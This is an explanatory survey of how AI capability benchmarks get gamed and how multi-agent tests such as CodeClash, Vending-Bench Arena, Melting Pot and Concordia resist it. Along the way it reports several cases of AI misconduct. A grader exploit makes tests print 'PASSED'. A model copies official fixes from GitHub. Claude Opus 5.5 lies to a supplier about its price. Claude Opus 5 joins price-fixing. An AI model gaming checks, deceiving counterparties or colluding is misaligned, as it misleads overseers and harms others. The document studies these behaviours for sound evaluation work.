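# Multi-agent tests of AI capability that resist benchmark gaming

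## How capability tests are gamed and what changes when agents face each other

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions with an answer key. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, each with a whole number as its answer. A program checks the model's final answers to the test problems against the key, and the score is the share that are correct. Programming benchmarks work similarly, but use automatic checks on the model's code instead of a key.

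People read a benchmark score as evidence of an ability that should carry over to problems outside the benchmark. Benchmark gaming means raising the score without improving that ability. It doesn't have to be dishonest, because a company that gathers its training text from the public internet will pick up published test questions unless it filters them out.

### How a score rises while ability stays put

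The most direct way to game a capability test is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which copies of one small open model were given extra training. One copy trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the questions in six benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for the clean copy. On two of the six, the contaminated copy also beat one trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

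A developer can also train a model on imitations of the test questions, or train it to answer in the format that the grader scores highly. The model then overfits, which means it does well on the particular items or opponents in the test but less well on new ones of the same kind.

A developer can raise a reported score without special training by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each of which would get 70 percent right in the long run, and tries them all on a 500-question test. Chance typically moves each score by about two points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the ten will score about three points too high on average, purely from luck. The same thing can happen on interactive leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Developers tried several private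 versions there and published only the best.

Luck can also inflate a result when a developer runs one model several times and publishes only the highest score. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents household tasks that require them to share information, and ran each task three times. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39.2 percent of attempts. It solved 62.5 percent of the tasks at least once in three tries, but only 12.5 percent all three times. The paper reports all three figures. A launch announcement that gave only the 62.5 percent would be accurate but would give readers a very different impression of the model.

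Comparison tables can also be gamed. A model's score depends on its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code through which it acts in a test. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that a new model may get a fresh run with a carefully tuned harness while its rivals are listed with old or borrowed scores. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9 percent for its model Opus 5, and Meta reported 50.3 percent for the same model. Marie reasonably doubts that a gap this large reflects the model itself.

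The remaining way to game a test is to exploit the grader or the environment around it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, defines this as "pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work". In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) audited a popular programming benchmark and found that a scripted agent could get full marks without touching the code it had to repair, by replacing the Python program on the test machine with a script that printed the word "PASSED". They also describe a frontier model that copied the official fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, 237 of those solutions held up, so the model could have solved about two-thirds of the tasks without copying. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Poolside, states that the official versions of all four agent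 benchmarks it uses were open to some exploit of this type.

### Contamination under controlled conditions

To measure how much contamination and overfitting inflate scores, researchers need a second test that matches the first but that no model can have seen. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built one for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new problems without help from language models, had others solve each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and discarded problems where the two answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 made it into the new test, GSM1k.

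Three checks suggested that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

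A drop on GSM1k is therefore hard to explain by difficulty. Scores fell by up to 8 percent, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also measured how readily each model would generate the text of the GSM8K test, as a sign of memorisation, and found a real but loose correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. One of the most overfit models showed little sign of having memorised the questions, and another family showed no drop even though its training data contained a few of them. Training on similar data, or choosing among model versions by their GSM8K score, could account for part of the drop.

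Newer results undercut the reassuring part of that 2024 finding. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar comparison on programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination. The paper compares models' scores on 89 of the tasks in their original form and with slightly altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The altered tasks may be harder, which would lower scores even without overfitting, so these drops are less clear evidence of overfitting than the GSM1k ones. But they are much larger and come from recent, capable models.

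The same work found more striking evidence in base models, which have had only their first, general round of training. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to write the next questions in the test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the complete question and answer for 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80 percent of the GSM8K test.

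The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four to last. DeepSeek's base model lost 1.5 points. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, since a model that has memorised a problem might also be able to solve it. ERNIE's true level therefore probably lies between the two figures. The adjustment can also miss test items that a model has learned but never recites.

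Contamination barely affected frontier models on school arithmetic, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests why it could matter for them now. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs, with hidden checks on each repair. OpenAI found that all three frontier models it probed could reproduce official fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. Some of the hidden checks also require details the task never mentions, such as a particular name for a new function. A strong model can work out a sum without remembering the answer, but it cannot work out an arbitrary name, so memory helps a great deal on these checks.

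### Saturation

A test without these problems can still saturate, meaning that it no longer separates the models taking it. If every leading model can really do school arithmetic, they will all score near 100 percent on an arithmetic test, and the test will not show which is better.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, the amount by which chance would typically move it. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the leading scores bunch together. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, which means that the top five scores are within about 0.6 standard errors of one another.

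By this measure, 29 of the 60 were saturated. The share was 42.9 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent among those older than five years, a difference that could be due to chance. So age matters less than one might expect, and many benchmarks become saturated within two years of release.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculate it as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Scores of 90 and 88 percent on a 10,000-question test therefore count as saturated, although the gap would be unmistakable if the calculation used all 10,000 questions. When they switched to the full number, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the count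 of 29.

A benchmark can stop separating the best systems within months. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By October Dan and colleagues had repaired or dropped 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. On the cleaned version, the best system scored 99.4 percent and the next 99.1, a difference of about two tasks. Scores still varied among weaker systems, down to 87.2 percent.

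Faulty test items can also make scores plateau, which can look like saturation or a limit of the models. After progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to six points in six months, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed. They found defective checks or descriptions in 59.4 percent of them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts traced 63 percent of the apparent model errors they audited to mistakes in the benchmarks.

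### Agents in the same environment

A multi-agent evaluation is a test in which a model's result depends on what other agents in the same environment do. An agent here is a model together with its harness. An episode is one complete play of a game or scenario, and the pool is the set of agents that play one another. Some games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is another's loss, as in the chess matches between models on Kaggle's Game Arena. Others are general-sum, such as haggling over a price, where both agents can do well or both can end up with nothing.

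Adaptive opponents, open-ended outcomes and private material can help protect multi-agent tests from gaming. A test can have any one of these features without the others, though people tend to credit all of the protection to "interaction".

When a model plays against adaptive opponents, what it faces on move twenty depends on the nineteen moves before, so a memorised sequence is worth little once an opponent departs from it. The standard also keeps moving, because a stronger newcomer can always beat the current leader. For these reasons, Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, expects a winner-take-all game among models to resist both saturation and contamination. This holds only if the game leaves room for better play. In noughts and crosses, for example, two competent players will always draw, regardless of their other abilities.

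An open-ended outcome is a result with no answer key that could leak, such as a win, a vote, a deal or a sum of money. Players can reach it by routes the designer did not list. An open-ended answer format is different, because the model writes free text but a grader still compares it with a reference. Akhtar and colleagues found that free-text benchmarks saturate about as much as multiple-choice ones, but that finding does not apply to games.

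Private material consists of scenarios, rules, opponents or random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a game) that the organiser withholds from model developers. It works for fixed tests too. GSM1k, which had neither opponents nor an open-ended outcome, was private when Zhang and colleagues used it. Private material differs from secrets within a game. In EnactToM, agents hold facts that their partners lack, but a developer with the task files could still train on them. EnactToM tasks also have a fixed goal, even though several agents take part, because a task counts as solved when certain objects end up in the right state.

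The table lists the gaming routes against the features. Its entries are based on reasoning about how each route works, because all the contamination measurements above come from fixed tests.

| Gaming route | Adaptive opponents | Open-ended outcomes | Private material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | Weaken it: memorised play fails when opponents deviate | Block leaked answers, but not leaked strategies | Blocks it while the secret holds |
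| Tuning to the style of the test | Weaken it if the pool keeps changing | Do not block it: developers can train on the game | Weakens it, until the general format becomes familiar |
| Repeated submissions | Do not block it | Do not block it | Blocks it only if the deciding run uses material that no earlier run met |
| Publishing only the best run | Do not block it | Do not block it | Does not block it |
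| Tuned harness against rivals' old scores | Block the old scores, since rivals must actually play; a better harness still helps | Do not block it | Does not block it |
| Exploiting the grader or environment | Do not block it | Leave no answers to steal, but software or a judge still decides the result | Hides answers, but leaves faulty software in place |

Keeping test material private is the most effective protection against contamination, yet Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion. Still, they plausibly explain that once developers know what a test is like, they can optimise for it without seeing any of its items. Opponents that change make this harder because they give developers a less stable target.

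None of the features prevents a developer from running a model twenty times and announcing the best result. Preventing that requires a rule about reporting, which works best when the organiser runs the episodes and publishes all of them. Exploits of the grader need ordinary engineering fixes. Dan and colleagues cut their agents off from everything on the network except the model, and graded each repair on a fresh machine that the agent had never touched. A game server needs the same protections, because an agent that can edit the scores can win without playing well.

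## Choosing the claim to test and the kind of interaction

A multi-agent evaluation begins with a claim of the form "model A is better than model B at X under conditions Y". X is an ability, such as bargaining or writing software. Y covers everything else that could change the result, including the harness, the computing budget, the rules and the opponents. Once organisers have written the claim down, they can check whether a particular game would test it. If they start by choosing an entertaining game, the resulting ranking usually supports no claim beyond the game itself.

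The choice of game can decide which model comes out ahead. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write programs that competed in six games, and used the match results to give each model a rating that predicts how often it would beat another. Across all six games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated only 29 points above GPT-5, which means it should win about 54 percent of their contests. The ratings for individual games imply that Claude should win 93 percent of contests against GPT-5 in Core War, where programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer, but only 12 percent in poker. The broad claim that Claude writes better competitive programs is therefore barely true, and it hides Claude's large advantage in Core War and GPT-5's in poker.

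If a model can show a capability alone, a solo test is usually better, because opponents make the test more expensive and the results noisier. If the capability involves other agents, the main things to compare between kinds of interaction are how open-ended the play is, how well a model could do with a memorised strategy, how much luck affects the result, and how much an episode costs.

### Two-player board games

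*ZEROSUMEVAL* (Alyahya, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents a software framework with seven games. One is chess, a zero-sum game in which both players see the whole position. For each game, a program tracks the position, determines whose turn it is and what that player may see, and calculates the scores at the end.

ZeroSumEval gives a model playing chess several chances to produce a legal move in the right format, so the result mostly depends on the quality of play. If a model had only one chance, a strong player that occasionally writes an illegal move could lose to a weaker but more careful one. The claim being tested should therefore include the number of chances allowed.

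The published results cover only Meta's Llama 3 models, in chess and in debate. Larger models generally had higher ratings in both, but Llama 3.3 70B was rated above the much larger Llama 3.1 405B in debate. A jury of language models scores the debates, so that result may partly reflect a style that the jury scores highly. These results are a reasonable check that the framework works, but they are too narrow to support many conclusions about current models.

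Chess is not very open-ended, because the rules fix every legal move and a game can end in only three ways. Memory helps a great deal at the start, since books and websites contain enormous numbers of openings, but it helps less once the players reach a position that nobody has published. Starting from unusual positions removes much of the advantage of memory. Chess involves little luck because it has no dice, although models usually pick their words partly at random and White has the advantage of moving first. If each player makes 40 moves, a game takes at least 80 model calls.

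### Games with hidden information

ZeroSumEval also includes poker and Liar's Dice, in which each player sees only part of the position. In Liar's Dice, the players roll in secret and take turns bidding on how many dice on the table show a certain number. Each bid must be higher than the last. When someone challenges a bid, the players reveal their dice.

Suppose two players have five dice each, and one of them holds two fives. A bid of "three fives" is then true about 60 percent of the time, and "four fives" about 20 percent. Bidding four may still be a good move, because the opponent can't see the two fives and has to guess whether the bid is a bluff. A good player needs to calculate the odds, work out what a bid reveals, and predict how the other player will interpret it. Unlike chess, games like this therefore support claims about bluffing and decisions under uncertainty.

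A memorised sequence of moves is useless when the dice or cards change every time. General strategy, such as how often to bluff with a weak hand, still carries over, and people have published a lot of it for poker. Luck is a bigger problem, because a weak player wins many individual hands. A poker test therefore needs many hands, and although each one takes only a few model calls, the total is large. Organisers can reduce the effect of luck by dealing the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped.

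### Why near-perfect players tie in zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games have a mathematical limit as tests. Suppose two models take turns at each seat, so that neither has a built-in advantage, and a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If the game is finite, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some strategy averages at least 0 against every possible opponent.

Models rarely play such a strategy exactly, but they can get close. Let ε be the highest average score that any opponent could achieve against either model A or model B. Neither model can average more than ε against the other, so A's average score against B must lie between −ε and +ε. As both models approach equilibrium play, ε shrinks towards zero, and so does the largest possible gap between them. If ε is 0.02 and there are no draws, the better model wins at most 51 percent of the games. It would take roughly 10,000 games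 to distinguish a lead that small clearly from chance.

Two models can tie in this way and still differ in ability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even with everyone, including someone who always plays rock. A better player would notice that pattern and then win every round with paper, but would still tie with the random player. Adding weak opponents to the pool would separate the two players, but X would then be skill at exploiting weak players.

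General-sum games do not have this limit. Suppose two models each demand a share of $100, and each gets its demand only if the two add up to $100 or less. Demands of $50 and $50 form an equilibrium, as do demands of $80 and $20, because in each case neither model can gain by changing only its own demand. Perfect reasoning doesn't settle which equilibrium to aim for, and if one model demands $80 while the other demands $50, both get nothing. Strong models can therefore keep getting different results, depending on how well they predict, persuade and coordinate with one another.

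They won't necessarily do so. If every model learns to ask for half, they will all tie. A gap that persists may come from some models' habit of demanding more, which isn't obviously a difference in ability. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models. Average scores ranged from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100 in a zero-sum game about dividing troops between battlefields, but from 7.8 to 48.9 in a general-sum game about how much two rival firms produce. These results fit the argument but don't prove it, because equally mediocre players could also tie in the zero-sum game.

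With three or more players, the guarantee behind the tie no longer holds, even in a zero-sum game, because players can team up against another. This is one reason to expect a game like Murphy's Agent Island to distinguish between strong models for longer than chess or two-player poker.

### Negotiation

In the simplest negotiation test, a buyer and a seller exchange messages about a price, and each has a private limit. If the seller can't go below $1.00 and the item is worth $2.00 to the buyer, any price in between leaves both better off. A price of $1.40, for example, gives the buyer $0.60 of the $1.00 total gain. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

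A claim that a model bargains well needs a definition of success. A model that holds out for 90 percent of the gain but closes only 30 percent of its negotiations averages 27 percent of the available gain. One that settles for half and closes 90 percent averages 45 percent. A table that listed only the average share in completed deals would rank the first model higher, even though it gained less overall.

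In *Vending-Bench 2*, a realistic test from Andon Labs, a model buys stock for a vending machine by emailing suppliers, some of whom quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. The leading models tend to get good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers. But because the suppliers are part of the environment rather than models in the pool, a developer could tune a model to them.

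Negotiation is open-ended, so a model can succeed in ways that the organiser may not want to reward. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. Whether this makes Opus a better negotiator depends on whether the ability being tested includes lying, so the organiser should decide that in advance.

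Memorised prices are of little use if each negotiation has new private price limits, though general tactics such as opening with an extreme offer still carry over. The limits also add luck, because some leave much more to bargain over than others. Running each negotiation again with the roles swapped reduces this effect. A negotiation may need only a dozen messages, so repeating it takes little compute.

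### A long business simulation in a shared market

Business simulations support claims about how well a model stays organised over a long period. The original test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), had each model run a vending machine alone. Every model failed in some runs, for instance because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules.

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models at the same location, each with its own machine. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score. A suitable claim to test in the Arena would be that model A earns more than model B over a simulated year of competition with a named set of rivals.

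In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four Arena games between GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol won three. The table also gives the averages from six solo runs per model.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Four games are very few. Even if three models were equally good, there would be a one-in-three chance that one of them would win at least three of the four. The evidence for GPT-6 Sol is stronger than the win count alone, since it also had the highest average in Arena and did much better than the other two when each ran alone. The order of Opus and Grok in Arena means almost nothing, because they finished only $164 apart.

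All three models earned less in Arena than alone. A model's Arena balance depends on how its rivals behave, so a balance earned alongside a rival willing to fix prices is not comparable with one earned in a price war. Andon Labs reports that the earlier Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing arrangements in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and never took part.

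Knowing how the simulation works does not guarantee a good score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of a post by Andon Labs, describes a solo run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper, including that each product had its own price sensitivity and base level of sales. The model suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution. A developer who trained a model on many copies of the simulation might still raise its score a lot.

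A score in dollars can mislead when every business loses money, because the model that does least can rank first. In Andon Labs' newer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models ran five businesses each and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

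Long simulations are expensive. Each model produces 60 to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) in a solo run, which cost $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If the models use about as many tokens in Arena, a game with GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 costs around $580 before adding other players. Short games cost far less. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) ran 30 battle-royale games among eleven models for $482, or about $16 a game.

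### Programs that compete for their authors

In CodeClash, each model writes and revises a program that plays games for it, so the test supports claims about improving software towards a goal. A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, both models get up to 30 turns to edit their code, and then the two programs compete. The results and logs go into each model's folder before the next round. A model remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what it has written down in its folder, and it can't see its opponent's code.

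Yang and colleagues ran ten tournaments for every pair of models in each of the six games, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. The overall ratings below are for models available in 2025.

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 |
| o3 | 1343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1004 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 952 |

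Even the best models recovered poorly from losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 percent of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models fail to rethink a losing strategy. But part of the drop occurs because a model that has just lost is more likely than usual to be facing a strong opponent. Isolating adaptation would require comparing rounds against the same opponent.

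Models also competed against programs written by people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not win a single round against an expert's program. In a separate test, models had to beat ranked human programs one after another, 58 in the game RobotRumble and 264 in Core War, and none reached the top. The results make more sense if rank 1 is the strongest program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have got furthest in RobotRumble, at 43, and GPT-5 in Core War, at 201, which fits their higher ratings in those games and the paper's conclusion that a large gap to human experts remained. However, the paper names GPT-5 mini as the best climber, at ranks 57 and 260, which would be very close to the top only if rank 1 were the weakest program.

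The objective in each game is fixed, but models can pursue it with any code. Programmers have published strong programs for several of these games, so a model that remembers one could start with a considerable advantage. It would still have to improve the program when an opponent finds a way to beat it.

Luck within a game matters less than in live play, because a finished program can play again and again at almost no cost. More players bring more of it. In Core War tournaments with six models, the winner changed from one round to the next 48.4 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent with two. The expensive part is the editing, at up to 900 model turns per tournament. A tournament took 75 minutes on average, so the whole study needed about 2,100 hours of running time. (The paper's figure of 2.4 million hours must be a slip.)

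### Models that set problems for each other

A test can also have the models write the questions. In ZeroSumEval's MathQuiz, one model receives a target answer and has to write a difficult maths problem with that answer. The software then gives the problem back to the same model without the target. If the model can't reach the right answer, it fails. Otherwise, the opponent tries the problem, and the first model wins if the opponent gets it wrong. PyJail works similarly, but the first model writes a short program that guards a secret, and the opponent tries to extract the secret.

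This supports an unusual claim, that A can find problems that it can solve and B can't. The format is open-ended and discourages copying famous problems, because an opponent has probably memorised them too. But the check only shows that the model that wrote the problem can reproduce the answer. A developer could train a model to associate the phrase "blue harp" with the number 417, and the model could then ask which number "blue harp" stands for. It would pass the check, and no opponent could answer. The rules must also require that a problem contain everything needed to solve it.

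*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses judges instead. In the Marbles level of its elimination contest, one model asks another a question, then takes a chip if the answer is wrong or gives one up if it is right. The questioner sees each result and can aim the next question at a weakness. A strong language model and human judges decide the outcomes. This allows questions that software could not check, but the ranking then depends on the judges. Only models that had survived three earlier levels played Marbles, so the results describe a selected group.

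A model's result depends partly on luck, since topics and opponents vary. An exchange takes only a few model calls, although hard problems may need long reasoning.

### How a ranking without a ceiling can saturate

Chen and colleagues call their contest "never-saturating" because the difficulty rises with the strength of the opponents. A rating has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100. If each new model beats the previous leader 75 percent of the time, the leading rating goes up by about 190 points with every release.

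A rating only records how often models beat one another. If the five strongest models beat one another about equally often, their ratings will be nearly equal, whether those ratings are around 1,400 or 4,000, and the ranking has saturated. Adding harder opponents does not prevent this if all the leading models do equally well against them. Small gaps also take many matches to confirm. In CodeClash, a 54 percent win rate separates the top two models, and it would take about 600 matches between them to distinguish that from an even split.

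Strong models might beat each other about equally often because the game leaves no room for better play, because luck decides most matches or because the models are about equally good. An organiser can investigate this by adding a much stronger reference player, such as a chess engine. If it consistently beats all the models, better play is possible and the models are close in ability. An expert program won every round against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in CodeClash, which shows that the game left plenty of room for better play in 2025. Vending-Bench 2 seems to leave room as well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, almost four times the leading balance.

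### Matching the interaction to the claim

Testing a narrow capability may take only one kind of interaction. A broad one, such as strategic reasoning, needs several; Kaggle's Game Arena, for example, uses ten games. The results for each kind should be reported separately as well as in an average, because the average alone will hide differences as large as those between Core War and poker. The entries below are judgements based on the rules and cases above, and they assume a typical version of each test.

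| Interaction | X it can support | Open-endedness | Help from memorised strategy | Luck | Cost of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player board game | Planning with the whole position in view | Low | High in the opening, then lower | Low | Tens to hundreds of model calls |
| Hidden-information game | Decisions under uncertainty, bluffing | Low to moderate | Moderate: general strategy carries over | High in a single hand | A few calls per hand, but many hands |
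| Negotiation | Reaching good deals | High | Low for prices, moderate for tactics | Moderate | About a dozen messages |
| Business in a shared market | Staying organised and profitable among rivals | High | Uncertain: recalling the design did not save Fable 5.2 | High when there are few games | Hundreds of dollars |
| Competing programs | Improving software from feedback | High in method, fixed in objective | Moderate to high where strong programs are public | Low with two players, higher with six | Up to 900 model turns |
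| Setting problems for each other | Finding problems that only the author can solve | High | Low for famous problems, high for secret codes | Moderate | A few calls per problem |

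## Keeping scenarios, rules and opponents private

Developers can train a model for a test only if they know roughly what the test will contain. An organiser can limit that knowledge by withholding random seeds, opponents, rules or whole scenarios. Withholding each one blocks a different kind of preparation.

| Withheld | What this prevents | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Memorising particular deals, dice rolls or starting positions | Train on the same game with other seeds |
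| Opponents | Learning the weaknesses of particular players | Learn the game and practise against other players |
| Rules, such as what each card does | Working out strategies before the test | Train on games of the same kind |
| Scenarios | Preparing for a particular situation and its incentives | Train on similar situations and learn the test's format |

A program can draw new seeds for every episode with almost no effort. New scenarios take much more work because people have to write them and try them out. The preparation in the last column isn't always benchmark gaming, since a model that practises on many card games may get better at card games in general. The preparation is gaming when the improvement doesn't extend beyond games that resemble the test.

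### Melting Pot

An influential design for withholding opponents comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues kept the games and changed the other players, because building a new game for every test takes a lot of work.

Leibo and colleagues call the world of a game, including its map, objects and physical rules, the substrate. The background population consists of the agents that the organisers put into that world. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario, and the team made more than 80 scenarios from 21 substrates. Developers can train their agents in a substrate for as long as they like, but never with its background population.

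The agents under test outnumber the background agents in resident mode and are outnumbered by them in visitor mode. The substrate Clean Up shows why a test needs both modes. Players earn rewards by harvesting berries, which grow only while someone keeps a river clean. An agent that never cleans may do well as a lone visitor among agents that do, but when most players behave as it does, the river gets dirty and the berries stop growing. The score in both modes is the average reward of the agents under test.

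Testing with unfamiliar players revealed overfitting that ordinary training scores had not shown. Some agents had learned to maximise the group's reward in a game where cooperation earns a high reward but leaves a player open to betrayal. They did about as well as agents trained to be selfish when they played among themselves, but scored closer to random play with the background population. They had learned only to cooperate, so other agents took advantage of them.

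Leibo and colleagues also trained "exploiters" directly on individual test scenarios, which gives a rough idea of how much a leaked scenario could raise an agent's score. In Capture the Flag, the exploiters scored far higher than ordinary agents. In some other games they scored lower, partly because the background players were too strong to learn against from scratch.

Melting Pot is openly available, so only the research protocol stops a developer from training on the test scenarios. The benchmark also tests a fairly narrow kind of novelty. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents are supposed to know the substrate already, so a good score is evidence that they can handle unfamiliar partners, but not unfamiliar games.

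*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that kept the background players secret. The organisers made 51 new scenarios in four known substrates. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training an agent, and included a way to tell its own agents from the background players. Teams with high scores often left the background players badly off. In one video, two agents from the same team eliminated the only outsider and then divided the territory between themselves.

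Tešić, Zhao and colleagues later reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score* (2025). They labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it required and estimated how well each entry handled them. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries cooperated better. Keeping the opponents secret had stopped teams from studying them, but teams could still tune their agents to the four substrates and to a scoring rule that ignored everyone else's reward. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

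### The Concordia Contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor for language models that many of the same organisers ran in 2024. Concordia is software for simulating social situations in text. Agents write what they want to do in ordinary language, and a component called the Game Master decides what happens.

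The contest had five substrates:

- friends choosing a pub, each with their own favourite
- merchants haggling over fruit
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- workers deciding whether to strike
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma

All five reward cooperation but give each agent some reason to be selfish. The organisers made scenarios by varying the time, place and number of players. As in Melting Pot, they ran the scenarios in resident and visitor modes.

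Every entry used the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, so richer teams couldn't win by using a stronger one. Teams submitted only the harness around the model, such as code for memory, planning and calculation, and the rules capped the number of model calls per step. The contest therefore compared harnesses and can't show which language model is best. To compare models, an organiser would give every model the same harness and could keep the rest of the design.

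The development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024. Teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios, but these scores didn't count towards the final result. The organisers then ran the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios with background players that the teams had never met, some of them deliberately uncooperative. In all, 197 people took part and made 878 submissions, and 25 teams entered a final agent.

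Raw scores from different scenarios weren't comparable, so the organisers ranked the entries with Elo, the rating system from chess. In Elo, a lead of 100 points means that a player should win about 64 percent of the time. The top five entries then went into a cross-play round, where they met one another along with the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Cross-play opponents are private in a useful way, because no team has access to its rivals' code. (Teams did study the leaderboard and guess at rivals' methods from the agents' names, so a few chose misleading names.)

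| Entry | Elo on held-out scenarios | Elo in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

The leader on the held-out scenarios came last in cross-play, behind the baseline, and the fourth-placed entry won. Before cross-play, the five entries were within 26 points of one another, and a 26-point lead corresponds to winning about 54 percent of the time, so their order was not very secure. The former leader's last place also depends on the rating method. When Smith and colleagues recalculated the cross-play results with three voting methods, it came fourth and the baseline came last. The top three stayed the same under every method.

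Scores were low overall, averaging 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result in each scenario (0) to the best (1), and only five entries clearly beat the baseline. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included abilities such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination. This is consistent with the contest measuring those abilities, but with eight labels and only 14 scenarios, a label could easily coincide with something else that made a scenario hard.

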